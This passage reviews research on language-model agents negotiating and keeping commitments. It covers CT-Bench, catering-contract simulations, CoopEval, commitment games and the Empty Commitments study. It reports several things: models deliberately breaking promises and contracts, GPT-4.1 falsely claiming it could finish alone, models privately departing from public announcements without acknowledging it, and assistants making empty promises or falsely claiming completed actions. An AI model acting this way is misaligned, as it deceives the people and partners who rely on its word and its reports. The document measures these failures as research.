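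Newer models still have trouble coordinating their actions through conversation. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in a game where two agents discuss how to share a stock of resources and then place separate orders. If the combined orders exceed the supply, both get nothing. Each model could find the best division alone with full information. In pairs, they ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds, and in 24.7 per cent when their goals conflicted most. Some of these pairs may never have agreed on a division, but Yao and colleagues also found agents that lost track of commitments they had made earlier in the conversation. No program turned their words into binding terms, so an agent could agree to one order and place another.

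## CT-Bench: the same models with and without enforceable contracts

CT-Bench (July 2026) runs the same language models on the same boards with and without a program that enforces their agreements. It is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of how binding commitments affect language-model negotiators. However, it has only two players, so it can't test whom a negotiator approaches first or how a deal affects outsiders.

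### The board and the promise

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) adapts its game from Colored Trails, which researchers have used to study bargaining since 2004. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, and the other 14 tiles are half red and half blue. To step onto a tile, a player must use a chip of that tile's colour. Each player starts with 2 green chips and 14 of their own colour, so neither has the chips to step onto a tile of the other's colour.

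A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores 0. The shortest route takes six steps. A player who spends six chips on it has ten left and scores 20 + 50 = 70 points, so the pair can score at most 140. Each model's prompt includes instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if the model strictly benefits. The prompt also includes the best route for both players, so the game tests bargaining more than path-finding.

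Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs two chips from the other to finish. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips directly. They make "pay for partner" agreements, in which each promises to pay for a certain number of the other's steps. When a player tries to take such a step, the partner chooses whether to honour the agreement. One side may already have benefited by then, so the hold-up problem arises again.

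### Three kinds of contract

In the contract versions, the players first have up to eight turns of free conversation to agree on terms. They then play as usual and can still make pay-for-partner agreements during play.

A coded tile contract lists tiles and which player must supply the chip for each. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into this list, and both players must accept it. When a player steps onto a listed tile, the program automatically takes the chip from the partner. If the partner has no such chip left, the partner's score drops to 0.

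A natural-language tile contract starts with the same kind of conversation, but nobody writes a list. The judge model rereads the whole conversation at each step and decides whether the agreement covers the move. If it does, the program transfers the chip.

A points contract doesn't affect the tiles. Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and the program transfers the points at the end. This gives the partner a reason to help but doesn't oblige it to help with any step.

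### One promise, with and without a contract

Wyse and colleagues publish a negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on a mutually dependent board, where neither player can finish alone. Red's first offer covered the wrong tiles. Blue falsely replied that it could finish alone by a longer route, and Red believed this and improved the offer. Blue then noticed that one of its red tiles was still uncovered and wrote a corrected contract, which Red accepted.

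The players finally agreed that both routes crossed blue, red, blue, red and blue tiles before the green goal. Blue agreed to spend its own chips on Red's three blue steps, and Red agreed to do the same for Blue's two red steps and final green step. If both follow the plan, each spends six chips and scores 70.

Red's fifth step is the risky one because Red is on a red tile, every neighbouring tile is blue, and Red has no blue chips. Under the coded contract, the program takes a chip from Blue, who cannot refuse, and Red moves on.

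Suppose the players have only a pay-for-partner agreement, in which Blue promises to pay for three blue steps and Red for two red ones. By the time Red reaches its fifth step, it has already paid for both of Blue's red steps, and Blue can finish with its own chips.

| Blue's decision | Red's score | Blue's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for Red's step | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Refuses | 0 | 70 | 70 |

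Blue saves one chip, worth 5 points, and Red loses 75 points. The extra green chip in the actual contract would have reduced Blue's temptation even without enforcement. Red owed that chip only for Blue's last step, so Red could have withheld it in response and cancelled Blue's gain.

### What enforcement changed

Without contracts, the models broke 32 per cent of their pay-for-partner promises on average. This figure includes promises that a player no longer had the chips to keep, but with 14 chips each the players should rarely run out, so most of the broken promises were probably deliberate. The table shows each model's rate of broken promises and the pair's joint reward, as a share of the 140 possible points, over all 80 boards.

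| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward, no contract | Natural-language contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
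| Mean | 32% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Coded tile contracts raised the mean joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89, but almost all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The other three were already doing fairly well without contracts. How often a model broke its promises doesn't fully explain how much it gained. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises and did not improve with enforcement, while GPT-4.1 broke fewer than a quarter and improved by 0.16.

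Besides enforcement, the contracts add a conversation before the first move and a written plan of who pays for which tile. Wyse and colleagues did not test the same conversation and plan without enforcement, so some of the improvement may come from better planning.

CT-Bench also includes a version with ordinary trading, in which chips change hands at once, so there is no promise to break. In that version, coded tile contracts raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. The much larger gain under pay for partner suggests that enforcement matters, especially when one side has to wait for its benefit.

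### Who gained on the asymmetric boards

Coded tile contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On asymmetric boards, Red had the stronger position because it could finish alone. Blue's average score on these boards was 68 per cent higher with a coded tile contract than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. Despite Red's advantage, 49 per cent of the tile contracts on these boards gave both players the same number of tiles.

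Without contracts, no model had a game on these boards in which both players beat the score they could get alone. The pay-for-partner rules make this hard to achieve. Red can score 70 alone on a route with no blue tiles. Red loses 5 points for each of Blue's steps it pays for, so it gains only if Blue pays for at least two of Red's steps. Blue can pay only for blue tiles, so Red has to leave its safe route to benefit from Blue's payments. If it does, Red can end with 75 and Blue with 65, compared with 70 and 0 alone.

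Ordinary trading makes this much easier, because Blue can give Red two blue chips for one red, and Red can keep them for the points. In that version, both players beat their solo scores on 20 per cent of asymmetric boards without any contract. Llama Maverick and Qwen-3-235B did so on about 40 per cent. The zero under pay for partner is therefore partly due to how the players can compensate each other, not only to poor bargaining.

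Points contracts should solve this problem, since Blue can pay Red without affecting its route. In one published example, GPT-4.1 as Red demanded 20 points for a single red chip and settled for 18. If Red then delivers the chip, it ends with 83 points and Blue with 57. But under pay for partner, points contracts left both players better off on only 10 per cent of asymmetric boards, compared with 6 per cent for coded tile contracts. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game, but this never left both players better off. Even with a contract, the players still had to arrange the payments for individual steps themselves.

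Points contracts were also more lopsided, and on 39 per cent of asymmetric boards only one player was to receive anything. Red's advantage depended partly on knowing how much Blue needed Red. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position and chips during the talks, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it could not.

### Why natural-language contracts did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded tile contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language one. The program transferred chips under both kinds of contract, so a lack of enforcement can't explain the difference between them.

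Coded and natural-language contracts both covered about 2.6 tiles per game. The two players together needed four, so they usually had to arrange more payments during play. With coded contracts, they agreed on another 1.4 pay-for-partner arrangements per game on average, roughly enough to cover the remaining tiles. With natural-language contracts, they agreed on only 0.7.

In their written reasoning, models with a natural-language contract cited it as a reason 94 per cent of the time when they declined to trade, compared with 74 per cent for coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the agreement they already had. The difference probably arises because a coded contract shows exactly which tiles it covers, so a player can spot a missing one. After a long conversation with several revised offers, a player with a natural-language contract can more easily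 assume that everything is settled.

Mistakes by the judge model seem to have had little effect. It wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, each time because it confused a tile with one nearby. However, the check covered only approved moves, and a wrongly rejected move would do more harm because it could leave a player stranded.

GPT-4.1 and both Qwen models had higher joint rewards with natural-language contracts than with none, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick, the two models that had cooperated best without a contract, did much worse.

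### When different models meet

Most of these results come from self-play, with one game per board for every model except GPT-4.1. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on each board and got the same ranking of contract types. But with natural-language contracts, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points, so the single-run figures for other models could be off by a similar amount.

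A smaller experiment paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the 20 mutually dependent boards. The table gives the average scores, with Red's first.

| Red | Blue | No contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
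| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Without enforceable contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku and scored 7 to 9 points more. The contract removed this advantage but also lowered their combined score. Enforceable contracts add little when two players already cooperate most of the time.

Qwen-3-30B, by contrast, kept 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first. It took the help it needed and left GPT-4.1 stranded. It still scored 14 points more under a contract that prevented this, because it often failed to get enough help to finish when it could not be trusted.

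### Do newer models keep their word?

All six models in CT-Bench date from 2025. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation where a customer and a caterer sign a contract written in free text. The two parties then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and nothing enforces it.

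Sajja and colleagues tested whether models keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them. They gave each model 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that complied for as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

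The models' only instruction was to maximise their own gain. When the prompt told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to 3–13 per cent of games. These are shares of games, not promises, so they can't be compared directly with CT-Bench's rates, but they don't suggest that newer models make enforcement unnecessary.

Simpler games have produced similar results. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models announce an action publicly and then choose one privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 57 per cent of scenarios, sometimes in ways that benefited everyone. Most of the models did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

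### Payments and mediators in CoopEval

A contract can also make cooperation worthwhile without fixing anyone's actions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played in every combination.

Each player proposes a contract that sets payments between players for particular actions. The players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it. Suppose the contract makes a player who defects alone pay 2 points to the one who cooperated. The table shows one player's payoff in CoopEval's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

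| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. The contract still allows both players to defect, but it makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does.

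In the mediation version, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everybody knows in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Like a conditional commitment, this plan protects players who delegate from being exploited.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

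| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts' lead over mediation is small compared with the uncertainty and comes largely from GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B, which often failed to delegate. The gap between either mechanism and no mechanism is far too large to be due to chance.

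This ranking does not follow from theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can both sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repeated play and the fuller version of reputation can too, if further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the players still have to find a better one.

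Payments worked much better in CoopEval than in CT-Bench, where points contracts raised joint reward only from 0.77 to 0.78 under pay for partner. In CoopEval, a player makes one decision after signing, and a good contract makes the right choice obvious. CT-Bench players have to work out a series of steps and get their partner to pay for some of them, so rewarding the final result is less useful when they can't organise those steps.

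### Committing to a joint plan

A Markov Commitment Game formalizes the voluntary commitment rule from the flood barrier discussion, under which a plan binds only if everyone signs. Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks rather than language models in these games, so their results show what the rule makes possible for programs that learn from their own payoffs.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Suppose both players propose to cooperate, sign only if the other has also proposed to cooperate, and defect if they don't both sign. A player who proposes defection or refuses to sign then faces a defecting partner and loses at least 2 instead of 1, so neither gains by deviating. The networks trained with commitments learned to behave this way.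 Networks trained without commitments ended up defecting, as did those that used a payment-based contract method.

Another game shows why binding several actions together can be useful. In each round, one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. No single round offers a deal that benefits both, so players who commit to one action at a time never cooperate. When Zhu and colleagues let the networks commit to several rounds at once, the networks learned to take turns, which gives each player a net gain of 1 point every two rounds.

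Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of up to ten in a public goods game, where contributions to a shared pool grow by half. If the pool is then divided equally, as is usual in this game, each contribution of 1 adds 0.5 to the group's total. The last two columns below follow from that assumption.

| Players | Plans that everyone signed | Total gain | Largest possible gain | Contributors needed before contributing pays |
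|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7 |

Zhu and colleagues take the steady agreement rate as evidence that the method works well with more players. But groups of five missed a fifth of the possible gain, and groups of ten missed more than a quarter. Their total gains, 1.989 and 3.659, correspond to about four contributors out of five and seven out of ten, which are almost exactly the smallest numbers at which contributors still gain anything. With seven contributors out of ten, each contributor gains 0.05 and each of the other three players gains 1.05. Everyone has a reason to sign such a plan, so requiring unanimous consent protects players from a loss but does not give them a fair share.

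### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

Enforcement can't help if a party is unable to keep its promise. CT-Bench's coded contract penalises a player who has run out of chips, but the partner is still stuck. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in ordinary assistants. A chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow makes an empty commitment if it has no scheduler and won't run again until the user writes. Whether a promise is empty depends on the tools the agent has when it makes the promise, so a checker can detect an empty one without waiting for the outcome.

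The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as asking an assistant to remember an allergy or report when a task finishes. They tested assistants with no tools, with basic tools such as a calculator, and with basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to staff. Without tools, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, mostly because it told users what it could not do.

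The automatic checker sometimes misclassified honest refusals as promises. After allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the smaller models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. The tests used single requests from a user, not negotiations, so the rates don't apply to bargaining.

A scheduler reduced the smaller models' failures to 14.8 per cent but introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model promises a reminder and never sets it. This happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that required a tool, excluding replies that asked the user for more details, and with 1.2 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

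Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the smaller models. Telling the models which actions they could and couldn't take once the conversation ended cut failures by 21 percentage points when they had no tools, but had no effect when they had a scheduler. Strict instructions never to promise an action without setting it up cut failures by 41 points without tools, but made models with a scheduler refuse reminders they could have set 9 points more often. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones cut failures by 42 points without tools and by 12 with a scheduler, where refusals rose by less than 1 point. The rewriting removed promises the model had not acted on, but it did not set the missing reminders.

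## How the benchmarks record and score a sequence of commitments

An environment that enforces commitments has to record them, but its main score may depend only on how the game ends. The table below compares the main environments. It includes LLM-Deliberation for contrast, because no offer there binds anyone before the final deal. The second row covers the games of Benac and colleagues.

| Environment | Parties | What they commit | What enforces it | Can they undo it? | What players know | When payoff arrives | Main score | Language models tested? |
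|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Deliberation | 6 | Nothing before the final deal | Nothing | Yes | Own points | End | Share of games with a passing deal | Yes |
| Generated and document-based games | 10 or 22 | Single actions | The rules | No | Everything | End | Total payoff compared with acting alone | Only in the paper's first version |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Orders for units | Nothing; software in BANDANA | Yes; not in BANDANA | The board, not others' plans | End | Survival and supply centres | Yes, in the standard game |
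| RICE-N | Several regions | Minimum emission cuts | An action mask, or nothing | Not before the next talks, if masked | Not others' replies to current offers | Each period | Temperature and economic output | No |
| Automated Negotiation League 2025 | One centre agent and several others | A complete deal with each partner | The rules | No | Own preferences | After the last deal | Average utility in both roles | No |
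| Supply Chain Management League | Many factories | Deliveries on set days | A penalty for shortfalls | Yes, at a price | Own factory and others' breaches | During the game | Profit | No |
| SidConArena | Several | Goods, swapped at once | The program | Only by buying back | Own stock and public information | End | Value of final holdings | Yes |
| TradeWar | 6 | Tariffs and import shares | The program | A later deal can cut a share | Own economy and a public board | Each quarter | Economic Health Index at the end | Yes, GPT-4o mini |
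| CT-Bench | 2 | Payments for the other's steps | Nothing, or a program under a contract | Only without a contract | The board and, in some tests, the other's chips | End | Joint reward | Yes |

Kong and colleagues compare families of benchmarks in a similar way, and mark Diplomacy-style games as having no executable commitments. This is true of the standard game, but BANDANA executes its deals. Some executable terms are not permanent, such as TradeWar's import shares.

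All the main scores measure final results or totals over a whole game. Researchers could learn more from the records, but how much depends on whether they also have the rules, the parties' payoffs, or a way to tell how the game would have continued.

### What the record can measure

A benchmark needs only the rules to check whether an action is valid, and the check separates rule-breaking, such as bidding money a player doesn't have, from poor judgement. In the catering simulation of Sajja and colleagues, the customers' proposals were feasible 96.5 to 99.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but the suppliers' only 69.0 to 88.7 per cent. Final profits alone would not reveal that gap. A valid deal can still be a bad one. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) gives the example of trading three Industry for one Ship.

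To measure delivery, researchers also need to match each promise with what the party later did. Wyse and colleagues do this by counting the promised payments that a player fails to make when they fall due. The results depend heavily on whether breaches are counted by turn or by game. In the catering simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol as customer kept to the contract on 83 per cent of turns before any breach by the supplier, yet broke it in 90 per cent of games, because withholding a single payment at the end is enough to count as a breach for the whole game.

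A delivery rate also doesn't distinguish a party that chooses not to deliver from one that can't. Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help analyse the agents' written reasoning, and classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6 per cent of suppliers'. They call this analysis preliminary. Where the rules enforce every commitment, as in Benac and colleagues' games, the delivery rate is always 100 per cent.

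Measuring the change in a party's immediate payoff requires a table of what each party values. This measure can show that a player gave up too much in a trade on the turn it happens, even if the player wins the game. It also penalises any useful investment. A player that buys two of the three Energy it needs for a Hypertech seems to have wasted its goods until it gets the third.

The change in continuation value corrects this, but it requires a forecast of the rest of the game. For SidConArena, Feng and colleagues define a rough estimate that adds the discounted future output of a player's converters to the value of the player's current goods. Suppose a player has goods worth 6 and converters that will yield 2 in each of three rounds. With a discount of 10 per cent per round, the estimate is 6 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 11.42. Final scores in the game aren't discounted, so the undiscounted total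 of 12 would be more accurate. Either figure includes what an early colony will produce. However, the researchers judged the Ship trades in their transcripts by the listed values of the goods, which leave out future output.

Benac and colleagues' exact solver computes correct continuation values for every state of a small game, assuming everyone plays perfectly. Researchers could use these values to score each offer, although the paper reports only errors in final payoffs.

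Replay needs no forecast, because researchers restore a recorded state, change one choice and let the same agents play on. They have to restore everything the agents can draw on, including earlier messages and private notes. TradeWar is well suited to this because a fixed seed makes its economy, validity checks and shocks repeatable, so most of the remaining variation comes from the language models. SidConArena is harder to replay because its players negotiate at the same time, so messages may arrive in a different order on each run, even though Feng and colleagues chose the model setting that varies replies least. Duffy and colleagues replayed one round of Diplomacy talks, but none of the benchmark papers appears to report changing a party's commitment and then playing the game to its end.

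### The loss from one decision

With continuation values or replays, researchers can put a number on a single mistake. The loss from a decision is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made:

L(d) = max V(d′) − V(d)

Here d is the choice made, d′ ranges over the available choices, and V is the final payoff the deciding party can expect after each choice. The loss is 0 for the best choice and is never negative.

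Suppose two turns are left at the flood barrier, B's and then C's, and each turn allows one deal between two parties. B can exchange sections with A or C.

| | B deals with A first | B deals with C first |
|---|---|---|
| All three parties agree and deliver | Yes | Yes |
| Final total | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| B's payoff just after its deal | −4 | −4 |
| B's continuation value just after its deal | 2 | 8 |

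If B deals with A first, C uses the last turn to demand the right of way. If B deals with C first, only A's section is missing, and A has nothing else to give. C accepts the early deal because, if it refused, the one remaining turn would not be enough to bring in all three parties. B therefore scores 8 − 2 = 6 points fewer by dealing with A first than by dealing with C first.

Validity, delivery and the agreement rate are perfect in both columns. The total is one point short in the first, but that doesn't show who lost points or when. B's immediate payoff doesn't show this either, because it falls to −4 whichever partner B chooses. B's later acceptance of C's demand is scored as a loss of 0, because refusing would leave B with −4 instead of 2. The 6-point loss appears only when B's options are compared at the turn when B chooses a partner.

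The loss depends on what the others do next. If A has a turn between B's and C's, C can refuse B's early offer, wait for A to make a deal and still make the last demand. B then ends with 2 whichever partner it approaches, so dealing with A has a loss of 0. The loss is also 0 in the two-turn game if C would never ask for a right of way. A published loss therefore means little unless the researchers state whether they assumed perfect play, copies of the same model or particular opponents.

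Sajja and colleagues calculate a similar measure, "regret", which compares an agent's payoff with that of a reference player that faces the same history and keeps the contract unless the other side breaks it. GPT-5.6 Sol as customer had a regret of −22.3, meaning that it earned 22.3 more than the reference player. Regret can be negative because an agent can gain by breaking the contract first, which the reference player never does. Without the gains from periods in which the model broke the contract, its regret was +7.8.

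The assumption about later play also matters for their negotiation results. They value each contract as if each party will keep it for as long as the other does. Because these models often break contracts, the parties might get much less than that value.

They also check whether a party turned down a better feasible offer than the one it finally accepted, which requires only the list of offers and a value for each. The rate ranged from 0 to 27.8 per cent for the three models as customers and from 13.7 to 31.5 per cent as suppliers. But the comparison is made in hindsight, and turning down 8 and ending with 6 isn't a mistake if there was a good chance of getting 12.

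### Methods from two-party studies

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* measures whether models act on what they infer about a partner. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, and a language model identifies the preferences each attributes to the other in its written reasoning. The researchers score every revised offer on concession, which is how far the offer moved in the directions the partner is thought to prefer, and on the negotiator's gain, which is the average movement in its favour on the terms it values most.

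Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1, and a buyer who thinks the seller wants more money raises its price by 0.2, a concession of 0.2. If the buyer's three most important terms are price, warranty and service, and the other two stay the same, its own gain is −0.2/3, or about −0.07. If it also asks for the extended warranty it wants in return, its own gain is (−0.2 + 1)/3, or about 0.27.

The main finding is that the models understood their partners but didn't use this to their own advantage. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. With 100 trials in each condition, the buyer's gain is about three times its standard error. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so there is stronger evidence that the list didn't help the seller than that it hurt the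 seller.

In Benac and colleagues' games, a program could make the same calculation from the utility matrix and check whether an offer advances goals that matter to the partner, the proposer or both. Like any measure based on immediate changes, this calculation would wrongly count a concession as uncompensated if its benefit came three deals later.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measure the timing of concessions by fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers. "Burstiness" reflects how fast the party concedes at the curve's steepest point. The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the negotiation outside the period of rapid concessions. If a party makes most of its concessions within 2.2 of six rounds, the index is 1 − 2.2/6 = 0.63.

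Shah and colleagues compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale, where the seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the two limits. In self-play with free-form messages, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Bargaining power also had little effect on the models' deals. A side given a better alternative or less time pressure often did no better.

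The price results are easier to trust than the index. The paper also describes the index as the share of turns on which a party refuses to concede, which doesn't match the formula. A party that never moves would score 1 by that description, but the formula gives it no definite score because a curve of any pace can fit a flat line. The talks averaged only five or six rounds, which is not much data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

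Concession curves also rely on the assumption that the parties bargain over the same thing in every round. With binding commitments, a party's offers may shrink because it has already committed most of its actions. A researcher would have to compare each offer with what the party could still have offered.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* separates binding offers from messages, so a program can calculate concessions directly. If a seller with a limit of 80 lowers its price from 120 to 110, it gives up 10 of the 40 points it could have conceded, or 25 per cent. Five models played 15,000 negotiations, with every pairing in both roles. The most successful model opened with high demands and then conceded gradually, which gave it the largest share of the surplus and the highest agreement rate. The buyer that conceded fastest had the smallest share and the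 lowest agreement rate.

This is only an association, because there are just five models and they differ in other ways. The prompt also advised all of them to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice. The separation of offers from talk is easier to carry over to multi-party games than the finding is. SidConArena and TradeWar already record their terms in a fixed form, but a binding offer in a multi-party game also has to specify which earlier commitments it relies on.

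### Opponents and scaffolds

CT-Bench, like the car-sale and house-sale studies, relies mainly on self-play, which can hide weaknesses that only other agents would exploit. If a model never makes demands like C's, B loses nothing in self-play by making an early deal with A, but the same model could lose 6 points against a tougher opponent.

In cross-play, the way agents are assigned to seats can affect the scores. In TradeWar, each type of agent runs three of the six countries, so six of the 15 pairs of countries consist of two copies of the same agent. TACTIC's score may therefore come partly from deals among its own copies. Games with one TACTIC agent and five others would better show how it negotiates with different agents. In SidConArena's tournament, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned models to the alien species to reduce the effect of unequal starting positions, but the assignments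 are unlikely to even out over only 20 games.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, meaning the prompts and programs around a model. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested a template that made both sides name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among pairs that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, though this difference could be chance. A scaffold can improve a step-level measure without improving the result, so researchers should check such measures against final payoffs.

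Sajja and colleagues found something similar with contingency clauses, which set out what happens if, for example, a delivery falls short. A prompt encouraging these clauses led models to include more of them but did little to raise the chance that the parties could fulfil the contract. Researchers need to keep the scaffold the same to compare models. Kong and colleagues instead compared scaffolds, using GPT-4o mini as the model throughout.

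### Sample size and cost

Scoring every decision produces far more data points than scoring every game, but decisions within a game aren't independent, because one bad early deal affects the rest of the game. Suppose 20 games contain 30 decisions each, and the losses within a game have a correlation of 0.2. The 600 decisions then carry about as much information as 600/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or 88, independent ones. If all the games use the same few opponents, the results may not apply to other opponents.

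Replays need many runs as well, because language models can answer the same message differently each time. If final payoffs have a standard deviation of 10, then 50 replays of each of two choices give a standard error of 2 for the difference between them, which is small enough to detect a loss of 6 but not a loss of 2.

Feng and colleagues report that each agent in SidConArena uses about 0.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a complete game. With four players, replaying a game 100 times from the halfway point to assess one decision would take roughly 120 million tokens. At the list prices in the bilateral trade study, with every token charged at the lower input rate, that would cost about $240 with GPT-4.1 or $32 with DeepSeek-V3. A hundred decisions would cost at least $24,000 or $3,200. Using a rough continuation value to select only the decisions that seem to have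 lost the most would cost less, but mistakes that don't show up in the rough value would go unexamined.
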